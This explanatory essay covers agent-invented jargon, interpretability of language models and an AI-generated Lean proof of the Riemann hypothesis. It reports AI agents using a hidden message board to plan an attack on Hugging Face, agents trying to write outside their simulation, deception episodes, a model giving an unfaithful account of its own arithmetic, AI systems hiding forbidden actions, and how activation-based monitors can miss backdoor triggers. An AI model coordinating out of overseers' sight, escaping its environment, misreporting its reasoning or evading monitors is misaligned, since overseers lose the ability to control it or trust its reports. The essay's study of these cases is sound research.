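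It is even harder to tell what the other agents understood from these messages, because most remarks in a simulated town have no correct response, whereas a doctor's instruction either helps the Veyru or doesn't. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that some of the difficult messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. The other agents may have learned no more from this jargon than the researchers did.

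Fernández de Lis lists the phrase "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" as indecipherable. SmarterArticles thinks a reader can work out its parts. Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop answering them. Perhaps the agent meant that a charge on idle money, together with agents remembering who had paid, would control spending in a way that nobody could ignore. This is a guess, and another reading could fit the words equally well. To choose between them, a reader would have to see what the agents went on to do about the idea.

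New slang doesn't always make messages hard to read. SmarterArticles traces "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on Mistral's model, and messages in the Mistral world remained almost entirely readable. Downes (2026) mentions in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that mixing models may reduce slang. But there was only one mixed world, and the phrase "cold read" came from it.

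Shorter words seem to spread more easily even when nobody rewards brevity. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, covers about 2.56 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names, but few became shared. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names were more likely to catch on. Exposure mattered too, and agents close to the one that coined a name were the most likely to adopt it.

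### Codes, jargon and languages without a translation

People could fail to understand agents' messages for different reasons. If the agents use a code, a person can read it with a key. If they use jargon, there may be no key, but a person can learn it by taking part or by reading enough of the conversation. A language with no human equivalent would be more troubling, because no key, explanation or practice would let a person understand it.

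"@D8fB" looks most like a code, since it replaced an English sentence that serves as its translation. If the agents discussed the change in English during the postmortem, the transcript would also contain a key. The key might go out of date, because a string's meaning can shift with use, as the meaning of "scoreboard" did in o3's chain of thought. But someone with the full record could follow the shift from round to round. The researchers also wrote the Veyru scenario, so its symptoms and treatments had human descriptions before the agents exchanged any messages.

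The Emergence phrases that people have decoded are jargon. "Clean null", for example, takes one sentence to explain. People already learn a similar style from AI coding agents. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the terse English of Claude Code and other coding agents, with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". It is surprisingly hard to read for people who haven't spent much time with these agents, but becomes readable with familiarity.

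In follow-up experiments for *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, separate populations of agents settled on different conventions. A person who has learned one group's jargon may therefore have to start again with the next group. A company that ran a thousand teams of agents could end up with a thousand dialects, too many for its staff to keep up with even if each one is easy enough to learn.

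*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest thing here to a language with no human equivalent. Agents played games in which they had to refer to images that had no existing names, and they converged on a shared set of invented words. The images were represented as points in a numerical space, and each word corresponded to a region of that space. A person could try to learn a word by looking for what the images it covered had in common.

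This would work for any grouping based on something people can see. It might fail if the agents grouped images by a numerical pattern that people could not see. A person could then memorise which images the word covered and still be unable to apply it to a new one. The lack of an English word doesn't show that this has happened, since people often have no word for something they can easily recognise. Philosophers disagree about whether a wholly untranslatable language is possible. So far, the agent experiments give good evidence of codes and jargon, but no evidence of a language that people could not learn.

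### Whether the agents were shutting people out

Emergence measured how many of the agents' messages people couldn't follow, which doesn't show why the agents wrote them that way. Yet the headline on Fernández de Lis's article claims that AI agents invented a language "to shut humans out", and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) also suggests secrecy. Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, replied that the study had not shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations.

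A group can develop its own vocabulary without planning to. In a model that Baronchelli and colleagues published in 2006, simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting. Competing names could eventually give way to a single shared one, although no agent could see what the whole group was doing. Centola and Baronchelli found the same thing in 2015 when they paired up volunteers to name a face and rewarded them for matching names. In groups where anyone could meet anyone else, one name spread until everybody used it. An outsider who arrived at the end would not have known the name, even though nobody had chosen it to confuse outsiders.

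According to SmarterArticles, Facebook trained agents to negotiate with each other in 2017 but gave them no incentive to keep to grammatical English. The agents drifted into repetitive strings, and the researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike. News stories then wrongly described Facebook shutting down an AI in a panic because it had invented a secret language.

Fernández de Lis's article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception in Emergence World. These are a reason for concern about the agents, but they do not show that the agents used slang to deceive, since agents can also deceive in plain English. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that people were reading their messages and others that nobody was. If the agents were trying to shut people out, their messages should become harder to follow when they believed people were watching, and they should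 give evasive or false answers when asked what a phrase meant. If they were only saving effort, being watched should make little difference, and they should be willing to explain "clean null" to anyone who asked.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used a hidden message board to share exploits and plan an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They developed some shorthand there, but according to Baronchelli, the terms that came to affect what the agents did included "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP". These are ordinary words, and a reader can work out how the agents used them. The main obstacle to oversight was that nobody was looking at the board. When investigators did read it, they understood enough to find that some agents had recognised the attack as wrong and joined anyway.

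The most suggestive link between new words and escaping human control is a single case in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*. After agents in one simulated town tried to write outside their simulation, they coined a burst of new names. They probably needed names for the many parts of a new project, since the names that spread through a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. But they may have wanted private terms for what they were doing.

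## Calculations inside the network and their translation into human terms

Even the agents' oddest messages were words or symbols that a person could record and ask about. Between reading one token and producing the next, however, a network works only with numbers. To follow that part of its reasoning, a person has to work out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them. Researchers have done this completely for a few very small networks.

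### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the calculations inside small networks that had learned to add the way a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The networks did the same kind of addition with 113 in place of 12, and they learned it only from pairs of numbers with the right answers.

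The method that emerged in training uses angles. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the networks represent each number as a rotation and add two numbers by combining the rotations. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°:

270° + 150° = 420° = 360° + 60°

The full turn makes no difference, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

A network has no hand to turn, but it can multiply and add. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

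cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 9 and 5, this is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. Both 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock have a cosine of 0.5, so the network also needs the sine:

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This comes to 0.866, which is right for 2 o'clock. At 10 o'clock the sine would be −0.866.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the whole procedure, which ends with the network scoring every possible answer. Each score is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer gets 1. On a 12-hour clock, if the right answer is 2, the neighbouring hours, 1 and 3, get 0.866. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbours get about 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network choose a wrong answer.

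The networks avoid this by using several hands that turn at different speeds. If another hand moves 150° an hour, the right answer, 2 o'clock, still scores 1 on that hand, but its neighbours score −0.866. When the network adds the scores from both hands, 2 o'clock gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and no other hour gets more than 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's networks used between three and eight speeds.

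None of this is visible in the weights, which are tables of numbers. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and found that a few waves accounted for most of the pattern. The waves led them to think of angles, so they looked among the weights and activations for the products in the identity. They also removed particular waves from the calculation to check whether the answers changed as their explanation predicted.

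Their explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues study grokking, in which networks like these first memorise their training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, start getting new sums right. Because they knew what to look for, they could measure the angle method forming gradually inside the network before the jump. The network later discarded what it had memorised. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a very different kind of network, which takes in and produces its numbers as pictures, uses the same identities.

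It helped the researchers that the networks were tiny and did only one thing, and that mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry centuries earlier. Even so, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums. Someone who understands the clock method can't assume that the next network uses it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

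A large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a sum for which the model later described a method it had not used. They built a substitute for parts of the network from more interpretable units, called features, and traced how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

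Researchers found that the network adds two numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Another computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only number that fits both is 95.

When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. People have written down that explanation many times, so a model that learns to predict text learns to give it. But written explanations of carrying don't show how a network can add two numbers in a single pass through its layers. Training had to find weights that produced the right digits, and there was no reason for the resulting method to match the one children learn at school.

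The model's explanation that it carries the 1 is therefore unfaithful, because it learned that description from people and got its actual method from somewhere else. The actual method is strange but not hard to understand once somebody has described it. If the model answered 85, the likely cause would be a rough estimate that was too low, not a failure to carry the 1.

### Concepts without names

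English can describe the feature for 6 and 9, although it takes a whole phrase. This may not work for every feature. People have words for things they need to tell each other about, but a network's internal categories form around whatever improves its predictions. Some of these categories may group things differently from ours, and others may depend on patterns that nobody has had a reason to notice.

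One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, no single word could describe what the neuron represented. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts before trying to name them.

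Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), now argues that they misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. On this reading, the neuron represents one coherent concept, which a person can see once someone points it out, though neither "cat" nor "car" is the right name for it.

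Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, goes much further and says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Independent work gives some support to a weaker claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job.

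Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because they are partly counting different things. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still have no idea why the network reached its answer, just as the child knew what every symbol in 17 × 25 − 17 meant and was still puzzled by it.

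Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose making up new words for concepts that have no name. They see interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. A new word could stand for a machine concept that people need to learn or a human concept that they want the machine to learn. It should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey precise information.

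A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To teach the model a new word, researchers can add another list and adjust only those numbers until the word has the intended effect. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that let them control the length of the model's answers and another that made the answers more varied. People could then use these words in a request like any others.

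These experiments show that an invented word can give people better control over a model. They are weaker evidence that such a word can help people understand a model, since people already had the concepts of length and variety. Teaching a person a concept that starts in the machine is harder, because researchers can't adjust numbers inside a person as they can in a model. The person has to learn from examples, as chess grandmasters did when researchers taught them concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

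### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to have software describe the activations in ordinary language. The simplest tools choose words from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find concepts the model is ready to express, whether or not they appear in its output. For each word, the lens estimates which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to output that word later, by averaging the effects of small changes in the activations over many texts.

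The lens can detect a calculation that does not appear in the model's written output. A Chinese news report, Max's *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭* (2026), describes a test in which Claude copied out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine", then "seven" a few layers later. In another test, the model silently chose a sport. The researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. So, at least in this case, the patterns affect the model's output.

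Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern the lens looks for belongs to a particular word, and that the model is less able to report on the rest of its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues describe the reportable part as sitting on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since made the lens better at picking up intermediate results, mostly by discarding noisy readings, but it is still limited to single words.

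Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. Each activation is the list of numbers at a single token in a middle or late layer of the model. A translator, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives these numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. To check the description, a back-translator tries to rebuild the numbers from it alone.

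The two are trained together to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the original ones. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the error is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A back-translator that output this average for every description would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1.

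This error does not measure whether a person can understand the description. In some early runs, the description became garbled even as the score rose. A chain of thought is under much the same pressure when training rewards only the answer. To keep the text readable, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both halves on these summaries, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and then started reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but the writing still got steadily worse during training.

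A high score could mean that the two halves had developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the back-translator was probably relying on what the words meant.

The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change what the model did. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often used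 "mouse" or "house". However, the method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

This edit might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse". A better test used a prompt that asked for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This second edit gave the model no number to repeat, so it seems to have changed something closer to the reason for the choice.

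The tool has also helped people find faults they did not know about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions kept mentioning Russian, as if the user were really a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian and often before the question contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

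### How a fluent translation can be wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the translator's description wrongly stated that the passage mentioned the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a set of royal annals. Such mistakes did not become rarer with training. A claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true, and broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes.

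They could catch the mistake about the annals because they had the passage the model had read. Nobody has a comparable text for checking descriptions of what the model suspects or intends. The measured error rates therefore cover only claims about what the model read. The error rate for claims about its reasoning, which people care about more, is unknown.

Researchers can still check whether such claims change when they should. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one run it chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test, but the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If descriptions like this reflect real suspicion, more realistic tests should produce fewer of them. Across eleven sets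 of tests, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate of such descriptions or left it the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This is decent evidence that the tool responds to suspicion, but the rate doesn't measure how often the model is suspicious. The researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each response. On the blackmail test, the tool found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

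The translator's mistakes are probably so plausible because it is itself a capable language model. If the activation encodes only "Korean history", the translator can add the title of a likely book. It was also first trained on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. The translator might therefore repeat the mistake made with 36 + 59 by giving the explanation a person would expect.

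Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. But an audit that relied on the descriptions could miss this kind of information, so the lack of trouble in past audits is not very reassuring.

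A description also covers only one moment. It can show that the model is representing a number without showing how the model got it or what it will do with it. In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. To confirm this, the researchers used a slower method. They traced the features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

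### Complete accounts and short ones

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for something like the clock result for a whole language model. It wanted to break the network into understandable parts and describe how they worked together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the team has shifted from this aim to work that could help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial ones are needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

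Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its model monitors on tools that do this. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. That seems about right, given the invented details in their output. A false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time, but when a monitor misses something the model can't put into words, the investigator has no sign that anything was missed.

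Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, who led the clock study, and others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could solve directly.

Both teams faced the same trade-off. A complete account of a large network's calculation may be too long for anyone to grasp, and a short one leaves things out. This is largely not a problem for the clock networks because their behaviour is so regular. A table of every sum on a 113-hour clock has 12,769 entries, and the angle method replaces them with a few lines of trigonometry. A language model has to handle Korean history, limericks and tax law, and there may be no comparably short rule for how it does so.

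Researchers can sometimes measure what is lost by simplifying a network's calculations. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. People can then try to name the entries. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers put the rewritten activations back into the model at a single layer, it usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The entries had left out a good deal of information that the model needed.

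Descriptions in English have the same problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut them down to two or three sentences, the back-translator did substantially worse. It also did worse when they removed contradictions to make the text more coherent, so some of what made the descriptions awkward to read was useful information about the activation. Even the full-length descriptions left between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained. A small part of an activation could decide the answer, so the percentage of variance explained doesn't measure how much of the important information the descriptions captured.

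Longer descriptions would not solve this for a human reader. The translator writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate much longer transcripts in full. Other AI models can search and summarise the output, but their summaries leave things out too.

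How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to do. The description "It estimates the size of the sum and looks up the last digit" is short enough to remember and would help someone understand a wrong answer of 85, but an engineer could not use it to decide which weights to change. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

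## Proofs that a computer accepts and nobody yet understands

Each line of a formal proof written in Lean has an exact meaning, unlike a neural network's activations, which somebody has to interpret. Anyone can download the file and look up any line. Even so, there may be nobody who can explain why the theorem is true. In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof like this for the most famous open problem in their subject.

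### Seventeen million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial. If this is true, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below any point and the number they would expect. In symbols,

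ζ(s) = 0 and s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … ⇒ Re(s) = 1/2

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of the complex number s.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for weeks and supplied some of the starting ideas, but parts of the finished argument lie outside his own expertise.

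He released only the Lean code, so there was no paper to study. The note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, which many people took literally. The following Monday, Alpöge said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had made the text longer for fun because "I can't produce anything readable anyway". Reading the code at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 197 days.

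### What the four checks establish

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. They had run four checks, which answer four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first is whether the Lean statement means what people think it means, and a person has to read it to find out. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a one-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake would be worse, since a statement that is accidentally too easy can have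 a valid proof.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in the library, Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statements of other theorems are harder to vet. Buzzard's post describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. In about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

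The second check is to run Lean over the whole library and see whether the code compiles. Dozens of people did this and got the same exported proof, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer. The check requires a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

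Next, the code has to prove the statement that the experts vetted. A library of 175,187 files could easily contain a definition that changes what "Riemann hypothesis" means, so the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. A proof could also depend on an added axiom that assumes what it should prove. Rubinstein ruled this out by listing the axioms behind the theorems and finding only the three that Lean normally uses.

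The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the checker. This had happened in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of a second checker called nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and the false proof exploited both.

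The community therefore ran several checkers on the Riemann proof, written in different programming languages by different people. They used an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have themselves been proved reliable. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes how Claude, under close human supervision, wrote con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory contains none. Lean's official checker verified that proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular. A compiler bug could also undermine this guarantee, so con-ron repeats the same method in another language.

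The proof could be wrong only if all these programs had missed the error. The theorem is as well established as almost anything in mathematics, and its proof has been checked much more thoroughly than most published papers.

### Two meanings of "proof"

The mathematician Terence Tao announced the proof alongside two results in fluid dynamics that were also made with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks the three by how "digested" they were. Digesting a result means turning it from something correct but opaque into ideas that people can grasp, teach and reuse. One fluid result had a paper that people could read, the other had a rough but broadly clear one, and the Riemann proof was the least digested.

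De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, had already given a reason to care about this order. They wrote in September, after OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion break down. They argue that an answer like this does not solve the problem, even with a certificate from Lean.

Their argument begins with what logicians mean by a proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A machine can check such a list without understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede call this the logical notion of proof and accept that a Lean proof meets it perfectly.

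They add that mathematicians also want a proof to show what makes the theorem true. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. You can prove this by noting that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so the rule still holds each time you add the next odd number. Or you can draw an n-by-n square of dots and see that the L-shaped border needed to make the next square contains exactly the next odd number of dots. Both proofs are valid, but many people feel that only the drawing shows them why the rule is true. An intelligible proof, in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, supplies ideas that people can grasp, share, connect to what they know and use to make progress.

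In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston argues that mathematicians' job is to find ways for people to understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of it. He says that people who print out the first 10,000 primes often find that they wanted understanding, not a list. He gives seven ways to think about a derivative, including as a slope, a rate and the best linear approximation, then skips to number 37, which uses the geometry of cotangent bundles and would baffle most people who know the first seven. He would therefore want to know who finds a proof intelligible.

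De Toffoli and Duede's next premise is that, in the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made it work. Whoever had a logical proof therefore also had at least part of an intelligible one. This is broadly right and explains why proofs earned so much prestige. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal of human understanding. Proofs no longer work as a stand-in if a machine can write one that nobody understands.

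De Toffoli and Duede also think that ideas without a valid proof are at least as serious a problem. Their example is Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces, which critics said held up the field because the insights came without complete proofs. In a newer example, Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI. People could read it, but they couldn't rely on it because readers using AI models had reported problems within hours.

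De Toffoli and Duede conclude from these premises that a real solution needs both logical correctness and intelligibility. The premises show that mathematicians want both and that missing either one causes trouble, but it takes a further step to conclude that a problem stays unsolved until people have both.

Thurston's essay is not much help with that step. He was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had criticised his way of working, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. He was defending good ideas whose written proofs were thin, which is nearly the reverse of the Riemann case. He also warned against assuming that mathematics has a single, firmly established theory of proof, and a definition of "genuine proof" with two requirements looks a lot like such a theory. Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded, and complained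 in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had drawn attention away from honest claims in publications and a reliable written record.

### Whether the problem is solved

The obvious reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that mathematicians can already use the theorem. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

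|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

On the left, π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard estimate that a computer can calculate very accurately. The π on the right is the usual constant. Nobody could ever count the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, but the estimate has 98 digits and the formula limits the error to a number with 51 digits, so we know about the first 46 digits of the true count. Before November, we knew those digits only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof removes that assumption, and people can use the digits without understanding the proof.

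Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Thurston recalls learning in graduate school that he could cite a result without reading all the papers behind it, as long as everyone in the field accepted it.

De Toffoli and Duede answer this in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, which applies their argument to the new theorem. They say that proofs are special because they give reasons for belief that don't depend on trusting other people. A mathematician may take a colleague's word for a theorem, but could in principle check it alone.

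A Lean proof requires less trust than they suggest. Someone who compiles Alpöge's code doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. They do have to trust the checking programs and their own computer, but they can swap those for others. They still don't get a reason they can understand, and that counts against the proof more than the need for trust does.

That lack matters most to someone who wants to build on the proof. The bare certificate for 17 × 24 was no help with 17 × 26. Mathematicians have conjectured a version of the Riemann hypothesis for still larger families of functions, and anyone hoping to extend the proof to those would likewise need to know how it works. Perhaps Claude could extend it without anyone understanding it, but mathematicians would then be unable to explain either theorem.

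Tao (2026) had raised a related worry in September, before anyone had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Engineers and weather forecasters know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, and a proof either way would not radically change what they do. The problem was valuable largely because working on it could lead to new mathematics. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil it as a source of further advances. This seems to be a risk, since a famous problem attracts less effort once everyone knows the answer, but it depends on how much people can learn from the solution.

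The Association for Human Mathematics is more critical. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it accuses AI companies of putting technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It says that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, and that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics. It also calls for democratic oversight of the companies.

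The association wrote this on the day of the announcement and added that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The checks reported the next day made that statement largely out of date, but they did not address the complaint about understanding. The worry about corporate power is separate, and would be just as strong if Anthropic had published a clear forty-page paper.

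It seems best to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that mathematicians don't yet understand why it is true. If "solved" required understanding, the problem would become solved when somebody published a good explanation, and the solver might be a person who had proved nothing new. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this. Sanderson wants mathematicians to give the best explanations the kind of academic credit they have traditionally given to new proofs. But calling the problem "unsolved" would suggest that the answer is still in doubt, and it isn't. In mathematics, at least, a checker can settle whether a statement is proved without anyone understanding the argument.

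### What the four-colour theorem already showed

Mathematicians had a version of this dispute fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer showed that you could shrink the map there, colour the smaller map with four colours and then use that colouring to colour the original with four. So no map needs five colours. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

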